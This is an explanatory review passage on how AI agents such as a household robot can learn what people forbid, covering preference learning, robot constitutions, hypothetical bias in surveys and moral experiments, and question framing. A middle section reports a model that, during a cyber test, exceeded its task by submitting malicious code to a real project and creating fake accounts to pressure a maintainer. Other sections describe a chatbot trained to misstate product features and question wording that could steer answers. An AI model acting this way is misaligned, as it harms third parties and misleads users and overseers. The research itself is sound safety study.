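People who want different things from an agent may still agree on what it must not do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to infer these shared limits from ordinary preference comparisons, without asking separate questions about safety.

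Lin and Brown assume that each person scores a clip by their own taste and then subtracts a large penalty for every unsafe step. Suppose a clip has 10 steps and taste can add or subtract at most 1 point per step. Taste can then separate two clips by at most 20 points. If everyone subtracts more than 20 points for an unsafe step, everyone prefers any safe clip to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown proved that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind will also score any safe clip above any unsafe one.

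This reward model also learns the majority's tastes. In one test, the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others and preferred a simulated robot to stand still. Adding the learned reward to a new task that required running would have rewarded the robot for standing still. Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a collection of skills, each acceptable to some group of people. On a new task, the agent can choose only among these skills, and it pursues only that task's reward.

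Across six simulated environments, this cut unsafe behavior, on average, to 2–3% of the level for an agent that pursued the task and ignored safety. The agent performed the task about 92% as well as one that knew the safety rule. As in most of the PbCRL tests, a program generated the answers from known rewards. When the researchers reversed some answers at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed, so someone who monitored only performance would not have noticed.

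The approach can't preserve a limit that only some people hold. If one family objects to the robot entering the bedroom at night and the other families like it, entering the bedroom becomes one of the robot's skills.

Detours can also reveal a limit. If a daughter drives to a pharmacy for a painkiller while her mother's painkillers lie on the table, she probably thinks that she shouldn't take her mother's. Merely walking past them wouldn't show this. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies this idea to movement. The researchers assume that a demonstrator takes the most direct route the constraints allow, so an otherwise unexplained bend must follow the edge of a forbidden region. Where part of the edge is uncertain, they request a route between two points chosen so that the path should touch that part.

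In simulated quadcopter flights, the method correctly classified 99.2% of sampled points as allowed or forbidden, compared with 94.2% when it picked the start and end points at random. It needed no demonstrations that crossed the boundary. But an optimisation program computed the routes, so they matched the assumption by design. People rarely take the most direct route, and the daughter might have taken a longer one because she needed to go shopping.

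### Cases nobody asked about

Whatever method the designers use, the robot will meet cases that resemble none of the ones people judged. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, suggests how to interpret silence about such cases. It treats a reward that designers wrote as evidence about what they want, not as a complete statement of it. The agent assumes that

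*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β*V*)

Here *V* measures how good the resulting behaviour is under the true reward, in the situations the designers had in mind. The number β reflects how carefully they chose.

Suppose the household robot's makers wrote rewards for dishes, laundry and stairs. If these rewards made the robot race down the stairs with the laundry, *V* would be low for any makers who cared about falls, and they would probably have written different rewards. The robot can therefore infer that the way these rewards make it use the stairs is roughly acceptable. But the situations the makers had in mind contained no tablets, so *V* is the same whether tablets matter a lot or not at all. The written rewards give the robot no evidence about how much tablets matter, so it should stay as uncertain about that as it was at the start.

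Uncertainty doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If it estimates that bringing the tablet has a 90% chance of being worth 5 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, the average is +3.5, so a robot that maximises the average will bring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent plan for the worst of the plausible rewards instead. In their main example, the designers had considered grass and dirt but forgotten about lava, and the agent avoided the lava.

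The same reasoning applies to answers. If the daughter was picturing her mother's pill box when she said the robot may fetch tablets, her answer is only weak evidence about whether it may fetch them from a visitor's pill box.

Designers also have to choose a default for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. They can forbid everything that nobody has allowed, as Zhang and colleagues did with their agent's side effects, or allow everything that nobody has forbidden. If the robot wrongly treats an action as forbidden, it fails to help, but someone will probably notice and give it permission, whereas the harm from wrongly allowing an action may be irreversible. For medicines, forbidding by default seems clearly better.

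But the robot can't apply the cautious default literally, because no two evenings are identical and it could never do anything if it needed permission for every new combination of details. Someone has to decide which differences should matter, such as the name on the pill box, and which shouldn't, such as the colour of the water glass. If the robot doesn't register whose name is on the box, it will treat the visitor's tablet as one it already has permission to fetch, and the cautious default won't prevent the mistake.

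Designers can also mix the defaults. For example, they can let a robot do anything in the kitchen that nobody has forbidden, but let it handle medicines only in ways that people have allowed. The robot must then distinguish medicines from things that look like them, such as peppermints.

### Rules written from imagined scenes

Another way to cover new cases is to turn judgements about scenes into general rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A constitution here is a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model receives with each request.

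The process started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change to each photograph, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new scene, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and drafted rules against the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program assembled the rules into constitutions, leaving out those that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.

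The researchers also used a language model to revise rules automatically. The model invents a hypothetical case in which following a rule would go wrong, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

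To test the constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered photographs, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. People supplied 1,140 labels for the test cases. The rules came from the models' judgements, so this mostly tests whether machine-written rules match human opinion. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to determine whether an instruction violated its constitution. In a second version, the researchers prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow the constitution strictly.

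| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| A short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution had the best average, 84.3%. But for a model with normal instructions, it added only about four percentage points over having no rules. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, because the model without rules had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. The long list helped most when the researchers had deliberately corrupted the model's own judgement. Specific rules, such as one against leaving a fenced area, leave little room for a corrupted idea of what is good to affect the model's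 answer.

The best constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review a constitution carefully before using it, but it seems unlikely that a family would review one this long. Amending a constitution didn't always improve it. After ten rounds of amendments, the average score of Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7%.

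These rules can also block harmless actions. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item. The researchers conclude that no constitution can cover every case and that a robot also needs common sense to interpret its rules.

An agent that checks only for violations is allowed to do anything that no rule forbids. Some of the generated rules partly reverse this default by requiring the robot to get consent before it acts or to seek guidance in unfamiliar situations. For the household robot, such a rule could be more useful than many rules about chainsaws, because it covers the white tablet even though nobody thought of tablets.

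### Knowing a limit and keeping it

An agent can give the right answer about a hypothetical case and still do the wrong thing when the case arises. One example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having the model retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

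*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it directly. The model often attacked in situations where its answer to the direct question was that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

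The model could give the right answer when asked, so it wasn't simply missing information that another question could have supplied. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An agent that reasons like this can accept a rule against harming real people and still break it by deciding that the people in front of it aren't real. Similarly, the household robot could accept that a second dose is forbidden and then conclude, for no good reason, that the woman must have missed the first.

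Correct answers about hypothetical cases are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave. Its designers also need to watch what it does when breaking the rule would help it finish a task, preferably somewhere it can't do damage.

They can also have a separate system enforce the limit. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They tested this check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into issuing a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The checker caught five of the seven commands with no constitution or special prompting, and all seven with one of the amended constitutions.

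That test was very small and assumed that the attacker had not also compromised the checker. In the AISI incident, the model itself produced the bad reasoning, without an attacker. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make a model harder to monitor. For example, a checker that sees the model's reasons as well as its commands might accept an invalid reason and allow the command.

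## Do people judge an imagined case as they would a real one?

When the woman's daughter tells the household robot that it may bring the evening tablet early, she is judging an imagined evening. She might answer differently with the robot at the bedside and her mother asking for the tablet. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say about an imagined choice and what they do in a real one. Economists have measured it many times, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. Psychologists have also studied it in moral choices, but in fewer experiments.

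### What people say they would pay

Economists estimate the value of things that have no market price, such as a clean coastline or the survival of a butterfly species, by asking people how much they would pay for them. The first prominent comparison of such answers with actual payments dates from 1972. The accuracy of these answers became a more pressing question after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989 and lawyers had to estimate the cost of the clean-up, as Crane (2018) recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*.

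Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) combined 28 of these studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They included only studies that measured stated and actual payments in the same way, which left 83 comparisons. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by 35% or less. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because a few ratios were extreme, the largest being 25.08. The lowest ratio was 0.76, which means people paid more than they had said they would.

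The bias grew with the amount people said they would pay. In the researchers' simplest model, when people say they would pay an average of $7.18, they actually pay $3.89, and when they say $26.55, they pay $10.24. Murphy and colleagues had no theory of why people overstate, and the other causes they identified depended on which variables they put in the model.

Later reviews drew on more evidence but reached different figures. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies for *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*. On average, people said they would spend about twice as much as they did. Hu told Crane that even this might be an underestimate, because the "real" spending also took place in experiments, where people may know that someone is watching. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) looked only at such goods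 and found an average bias of 21% across 77 studies. The bias was larger for expensive products and specialty goods.

Practice is one plausible reason for the lower figure. People buy ordinary goods all the time and know roughly what they will pay, whereas few have ever paid to protect a butterfly. If that is right, questions about what a robot may do with someone's medicine are more like the butterfly question, because few people have practice answering them.

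The evidence conflicts on whether comparisons give truer answers than direct questions, which matters because many methods for training agents rely on comparisons. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, in which researchers infer a price from other answers such as choices between products, overstated real payments more than direct questions did.

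Nearly all of this evidence concerns buying. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) reviewed studies that asked how much money people would want in exchange for something. Most of these studies showed no hypothetical bias, or less than is usual for buying, and their own field experiment with containers of honey found none. Letting a robot do something to you is arguably more like giving something up than like buying, so these results are mildly encouraging, although a decision about honey is very different from one about a heart drug.

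### Ways to narrow the gap

Researchers commonly use three techniques to get more realistic answers. In "cheap talk", they warn people beforehand that survey respondents tend to overstate, and ask them not to. In a certainty follow-up, they ask people how sure they are of the answer they gave. With "consequentiality", they stress that the answers matter, for example because they may affect a policy. Crane reports Penn and Hu's finding that cheap talk reduced the gap between hypothetical and real answers by 41%, consequentiality by 95% and certainty follow-ups by 99%.

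Later work complicates those last two figures, which look almost too good. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, confirmed that certainty questions can remove the bias completely but found that they can also overcorrect. For his dissertation, *Environmental Values, Stated Preferences, and Hypothetical Bias*, Penn (2017) surveyed people about paying to conserve monarch butterflies. Asking them afterwards whether they believed their answers would count was more effective than telling them so beforehand, which may have made the bias worse.

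The certainty question is easy to adapt to the household robot. After the daughter says yes, the robot can ask how sure she is and treat a hesitant yes as a no. If this overcorrects, the robot will fail to do some things she would have allowed, which is usually less harmful than doing something she would have forbidden.

Cheap talk is harder to adapt because the person giving the warning has to know which way people err. People usually overstate what they would spend, but nobody has comparable evidence on whether they are too strict or too lenient when they imagine what a robot might do. A warning in the wrong direction would push their answers further from how they would judge a real case. Penn and Hu (2019) also found, in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, that the technique works better when the bias is large.

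The setting that hypothetical choices are compared with also matters. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, defines the bias as a deviation in either direction between a hypothetical setting and a more realistic one. The review sorts settings into five degrees of realism, from an online survey to watching people who don't know that anyone is recording their choices. Of the comparisons it covers, 39 used the second degree as their benchmark, such as a driving simulator with real tolls, and only seven used the fifth. Most of what researchers know about hypothetical bias therefore comes from comparisons with settings only slightly more realistic than a survey.

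### Why equal averages are not enough

Some recent experiments have found no significant difference between people's average answers with real and with imaginary money, and economists have begun to ask whether real money is necessary. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that this finding supports using imaginary money only when researchers want to know an average. Most experiments are designed to measure how much something changes people's answers, and that effect can depend on whether the money is real even when the average answer doesn't.

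Suppose researchers ask many families whether a robot may bring a tablet from a box on the kitchen table. For half the families, the box has the patient's name on it, and for the other half, it has a visitor's name. Some families only imagine the situation, while others face it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Yes, patient's name on the box | Yes, visitor's name on the box | Average | Difference the name makes |
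|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Real | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |

The averages match perfectly, so the usual test would find no hypothetical bias. But a robot that learned from the imagined cases would give the name only a quarter of the weight it has in real ones. An agent looking for a prohibition boundary needs to detect such differences, because the boundary depends on which features of a case turn a yes into a no.

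Fitzgerald reanalysed data from three experiments that had varied both whether the stakes were real or hypothetical and another factor. The hypothetical bias in the average response often didn't predict the bias in that factor's effect, and sometimes the two had opposite signs. To rule out hypothetical bias in an effect, researchers have to test that effect with both real and hypothetical stakes. For a robot, this would mean checking a few of the features that matter most, such as the name on the box, against decisions families have really made.

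Hypothetical answers may also be noisier. Fitzgerald cites an earlier survey of 31 experiments. When the stakes were real, results in nearly all of them scattered less around the values that economic theory predicts. However, researchers have measured noise in different ways and rarely reported how precise their measurements were.

### One mouse or five

Paying for something is a different kind of decision from judging whether an act is acceptable. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) studied a moral choice using a version of the trolley problem with live animals.

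Each participant entered a laboratory at Ghent University and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the room without speaking. No mouse received a shock, but participants learned this only afterwards.

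Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% let the timer run out. Another 83 students from the same pool read a description of the scene and answered the question "Would you press the button?" Of these, 34% said they would not, so people were about twice as likely to refrain from harming the single mouse in the imagined case as in the real one. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two groups were equally likely to press the button (*p* = 0.017).

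All the students had also rated how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several in ten written trolley-type dilemmas. Those who faced the real mice had done this one or two weeks earlier. In the group that only read about the mice, people who approved more of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship). Among those who faced the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). In this group, though, people who approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort about the decision, and those of them who pressed the button did so faster.

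These results don't show whether a person's answer about a case predicts what that person will do in the same case. No student answered a question about the mice and later faced the real cages. The answers that failed to predict behaviour were about other dilemmas, most of them involving people. A robot that asks about bringing a tablet and then brings one makes a much smaller inference, because the question and the act concern the same case. The gap between 34% and 16% is more relevant to that robot, but it is a difference between two groups, so it can't show how many individuals would have changed their minds.

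It is also unclear how real the choice felt. On average, participants said afterwards that they had been 55% sure there would be no shock. But only 12 were completely sure, and most participants reported strong discomfort. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

The study drew several published commentaries. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that it was not the first such comparison, since they had published their own in 2014 and 2015. Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered the critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* They calculated that the real-life group was large enough to have at least a 97% chance of revealing a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. But the published figures imply a margin of error for the real choice of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The earlier ratings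 may therefore have predicted real and imagined choices about equally well. The evidence is stronger for the difference in how many people pressed the button.

Other experiments, like the one with mice, found that people were more willing to cause harm in more lifelike situations. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. They also cite virtual reality studies in which participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than participants who read the same dilemmas as text.

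That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, Hayes, Hudek and colleagues (2020) reviewed 68 articles on how well hypothetical decisions match real ones, and found that people often choose safer options in reality than in imagination. A family could be too strict when it imagines a robot doing a small harm to prevent a larger one, and too relaxed when it imagines the robot taking a risk. A designer couldn't correct both errors by shifting every answer in the same direction.

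### The same question on another day

Even if people gave the same answers to imagined and real cases on average, one person's answer might change from day to day. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured it in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the kidney study that supplied the realistic error rate for choosing questions.

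Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped from left to right and their details in a different order, so that people were less likely to notice the repetition. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but many dropped out, and the analysis covers 19 and 52.

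In one of the easy repeated pairs, patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 5, and A also had more elderly dependents and had waited longer. About 99% of all choices went to A, and individuals gave their usual answer 99% of the time. In a harder pair, B would gain 20 years and A would gain 10, and B could work more hours afterwards, but A had waited longer and had a dependent. Choices split 53 to 47, and individuals gave their usual answer about 86% of the time.

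Across both studies, people changed their answers at most 1% of the time on uncontroversial pairs. On the pairs that divided participants most, they changed them 10% to 14% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, or 10% to 18% according to its summary. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. For the hard pair above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for answers that matched. The number of details that differed between the patients didn't matter much either, since one of the easiest pairs differed in all five.

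How closely matched the two patients were mattered more. The researchers used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score both patients. Answers to the controversial pairs were less stable when the two scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43).

This is a problem for an agent that asks about boundaries. The robot doesn't need to ask whether it may bring a glass of water, because everyone would give the same answer today and tomorrow. The cases worth asking about are close to the line, where people disagree with one another and change their own answers. Boerstler and colleagues similarly argue that, in kidney allocation, answers to the difficult cases tell researchers most about where someone draws the line but are the least dependable.

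Asking the same question repeatedly helps, up to a point. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, and the robot asks on three different days and follows the majority, it gets that answer 95% of the time. But stability on the hard pairs varied from 50% to 100% between individuals. For someone who gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, asking three times raises the figure to just 65%, and she may have no settled view.

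She may also be indifferent, in which case switching between the two patients is consistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters, because the patients are not indifferent. Similarly, whether the robot wakes a mother matters to her even if her daughter has no strong feelings about it.

The researchers then used all 60 answers from each session to train a model of that person's choices, and checked how often models of the same person from different sessions agreed. In the larger study, they agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the models, since even models trained on answers from a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

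Both groups were small and mostly American, and none of the participants had anything at stake. A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses the first concern. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney-allocation choices. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, again mostly on cases with more trade-offs.

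The instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the most stable. For the least stable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate as time passed.

Keswani and colleagues also found that some people came to rely more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired, in which case an agent should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they really cared about, in which case it should trust the later ones. Both explanations produce the same choices, so the researchers conclude that people need to explain their reasons as well. The robot could easily ask, "You said no last week and yes today. Has something changed?" Most people can answer that, though they may not always know the true reason.

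### Judgement or conduct

Suppose the daughter says calmly on Sunday that the robot must never bring her mother a second tablet. On Thursday night her mother is in pain and crying, and the daughter gives her a second tablet herself. The daughter's action now contradicts the judgement she gave on Sunday, and the robot has both as evidence.

If the robot is trying to predict what the daughter will do, Sunday's answer was wrong. Most research on hypothetical bias treats answers as predictions in this way, which is reasonable because a company setting a price or a government planning a toll road needs to know what people will pay. The students who only read about the mice were also predicting their own conduct when they said whether they *would* press the button, and judging by what the other group did, too many said they wouldn't.

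A prohibition, however, concerns what people think is wrong, whether or not they would do it. Someone who believes it is wrong to read other people's letters, and who one day reads one, has broken her own rule, not shown that she held a different one. If conduct determined what people forbid, nobody could do anything they thought was forbidden. The people who harmed others for money did so more readily in reality than in imagination. An agent that treated their conduct as the standard would learn that harming people for profit is acceptable, which few of them would want.

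On this view, the daughter's calm answer has more authority because it leaves out pressures she would not want the robot to learn from, such as exhaustion or her mother's crying. Hayes and colleagues report that people weigh pros and cons more carefully in hypothetical decisions than in real ones, which gives this view some support.

But calm people can be badly informed. According to the same review, people deciding about an imagined case are more anxious to look good to the person asking, predict their own feelings poorly, think about the case in general terms, and are less likely to consider every relevant detail. On Sunday, the daughter may not have pictured how much pain her mother could be in. What she did on Thursday may have been a lapse, or the first time she understood the consequences of her rule.

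The mouse experiment is consistent with both readings. Perhaps the students panicked as the timer ran down and did something they thought was wrong. Or perhaps five real animals made the stakes more vivid than a written description could. Bostyn favours something like the second reading. In comments published by Medical Xpress (2018), he suggested that people can give the most socially acceptable answer to a hypothetical question because they don't have to live with the result, whereas in real life "the pressure to 'do the right thing' is much bigger". He also noticed that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic. This could mean that they thought they had done wrong, or that they thought they had done right but regretted the harm involved.

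When the daughter answers "Would you give her a second tablet?", she is predicting her own conduct, and what she later does can prove her wrong. If the robot asks "May I give her a second tablet?", she is deciding what it is allowed to do. That answer should be compared with the permission she would give on the night itself, not with what she would do herself. None of these experiments compares permission given in advance with permission given on the spot, so they provide only indirect evidence about how far a robot can rely on the answers it collects.

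The robot can also ask about a disagreement between judgement and conduct. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out to people where their answers are inconsistent. On Friday morning, the robot could remind the daughter of what she said on Sunday and what she did on Thursday, and ask which it should follow. Her answer could still be mistaken, but both objections above apply less strongly, because she is no longer under pressure or guessing what such a night is like.

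Until she answers, the robot should probably follow the stricter of the two where waiting does no harm, which for a painkiller means no second tablet.

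## Can the question mislead or change the person who answers?

The daughter may be calm and consistent and still give the household robot a bad answer because its question left out something important. If the robot asks whether it may bring her mother's evening tablet early, but doesn't mention that the tablet will make her mother dizzy while she is still walking about, the daughter may approve something milder than what the robot will do. The question can also change what the daughter thinks, because if she had no view about early tablets until the robot asked, its wording may have helped form one.

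### Descriptions that leave out the consequences

When doctors ask seriously ill patients what treatment they would want later, the question is hypothetical. In a trial described in *Advance Care Planning in Patients with Primary Malignant Brain Tumors*, 50 patients heard a description of the options, and 23 of them also watched a video. Among those who only heard the description, 22% chose care aimed at comfort and 26% chose care aimed at prolonging life. Among those who also watched the video, 91% chose comfort and none chose to prolong life. The trial was small, and the people who assessed the results knew which patients had seen the video.

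*Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* reports a larger trial with 246 heart-failure patients. Among those given a spoken description, a video and a checklist, 68% said they would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of those given only the description. The first group also scored higher on a test of understanding. But a video can persuade as well as inform, and these results don't separate the two effects.

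### Showing the outcome before asking

Chatbot training has a similar problem. In ordinary RLHF, people judge a chatbot's answer as soon as they have read it, so they have to guess what will happen if someone follows it. The answer influences that guess, so training can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating what the user does next and what happens as a result, then showing this to the evaluator before asking for a judgement.

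Their main test was set in an online shop. A customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer's utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the training judgements. In a check on ten scenarios, its preferences always matched those of the majority of 30 people.

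A chatbot trained on immediate judgements earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average utility was −0.71. In one conversation, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on judgements made after the simulated outcome lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in these two ways.

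| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows a risk of relying on hypothetical queries. People rated the harmful chatbot as highly as the helpful one before they knew the consequences.

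### When the simulated outcome is wrong or incomplete

Simulators make mistakes, so Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker one, the small model that the chatbot was built on. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. They argue that the method tolerates errors because the simulator can predict what a purchase leads to without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result of a bad purchase by describing the product misleadingly. The simulator's errors can still lead to wrong judgements, but they don't reward the chatbot for lying. ReQueST probably lacks this protection, because its search for the highest predicted reward can exploit such errors.

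Leaving things out can also mislead. Buyers in the shop learned only about the product they had bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought that one, and it did have adjustable racks, so nothing in the outcome showed that the chatbot had been wrong. Similarly, a clip of the mother taking her tablet early and coming to no harm doesn't show whether she would have been better off waiting.

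The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that cutting it off after *N* steps changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ)

Here *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If rewards vary by at most 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the limit shrinks only because the formula gives less weight to later events. If a drug damages the mother's kidneys a year later, the formula may give that harm almost no weight, even though it would matter to the family.

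### Wording that tilts the answer

Even when a case is described completely, the wording of the question can affect the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and had them compare pairs of routes. Each group of nine people saw the same pairs but a different question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people pay slightly more attention to the points collected along the way. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

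In a second version of the game, the vehicle could enter tunnels that took it to a random place. One question was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted people towards judging how good the decisions were instead. The effects and the groups were small, but the result suggests that even careful designers can misjudge how their wording will affect answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend choosing words that bring people's answers closer to what the learning algorithm assumes. An agent could use the same technique to get a particular answer.

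A question can also plant an idea. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* describes a 2000 poll that asked South Carolina voters whether they would vote for John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child. Shiv, who studies such questions, points out that people have to defend an accusation but can deny having said anything if they only asked a hypothetical question. A robot could do something similar by asking, "Would you let me bring the tablet early if your mother had been crying for an hour?"

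Neutral questions seem to have much weaker effects. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they will do something makes them slightly more likely to do it. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, and smaller for risky behaviour. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.06 for health questionnaires. These studies measured behaviour such as flossing and giving blood, not what people will permit, so they offer only limited reassurance.

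### One short question, asked first

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed limiting the agent's influence by asking "one-step hypotheticals", short prompts that get someone to picture a new situation and judge it for the first time. For example, if explorers found a living tribe of Neanderthals, should its members have human rights? Few people have a view on this in advance, but most can form one when asked.

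Armstrong proposes that an agent learn from the answers someone would give to many such questions over a short period, such as a week, if each were the first question asked in that period. The questions are short because a long explanation gives the agent more chances to argue for an answer. The period is short because people's values change, and an agent with more time could do more to change them. Each question is treated as the first because answering one can affect the answer to the next. For example, someone who has just said that Neanderthals should have rights may feel bound to say something similar about chimpanzees.

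The answers will sometimes contradict each other. One wording might make the daughter picture her mother in pain and another an overdose, and she could sincerely judge the two differently. Armstrong expects more contradictions here than with familiar questions, but thinks the pattern is informative. If her answer changes whenever the question mentions pain, the robot has learned that pain matters to her.

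Nobody can collect the full set of answers, because only one question can be the first of the week. The agent therefore has to estimate the other answers.

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this with someone pricing a small violin. Suppose we could see every answer this person would give, at different times and to different wordings. The average is about 5.5, but the price varies between morning, midday and evening, and with whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. The agent could take the average, or give the evening answers more weight because there are fewer of them, which would raise the price a little. It could also try to work out which time of day represents the person best, and whether their liking for handmade things is genuine or a passing reaction. The choice depends partly on what the person thinks about their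 own preferences.

In practice, Armstrong says, the agent gets one or two answers before its questions change how the person feels about the violin. It can make better use of those answers by studying how the same person prices other things. If the person always names higher prices in the evening, the agent can adjust a single evening answer downward. Similarly, the robot could treat a late-night yes about tablets more cautiously if it knows that the daughter says yes to most things when she is tired.

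### Revealing a preference or creating one

One reader of Armstrong's proposal asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or merely force people to choose. Someone might answer the question about Neanderthals at random and then find reasons for the answer to stay consistent.

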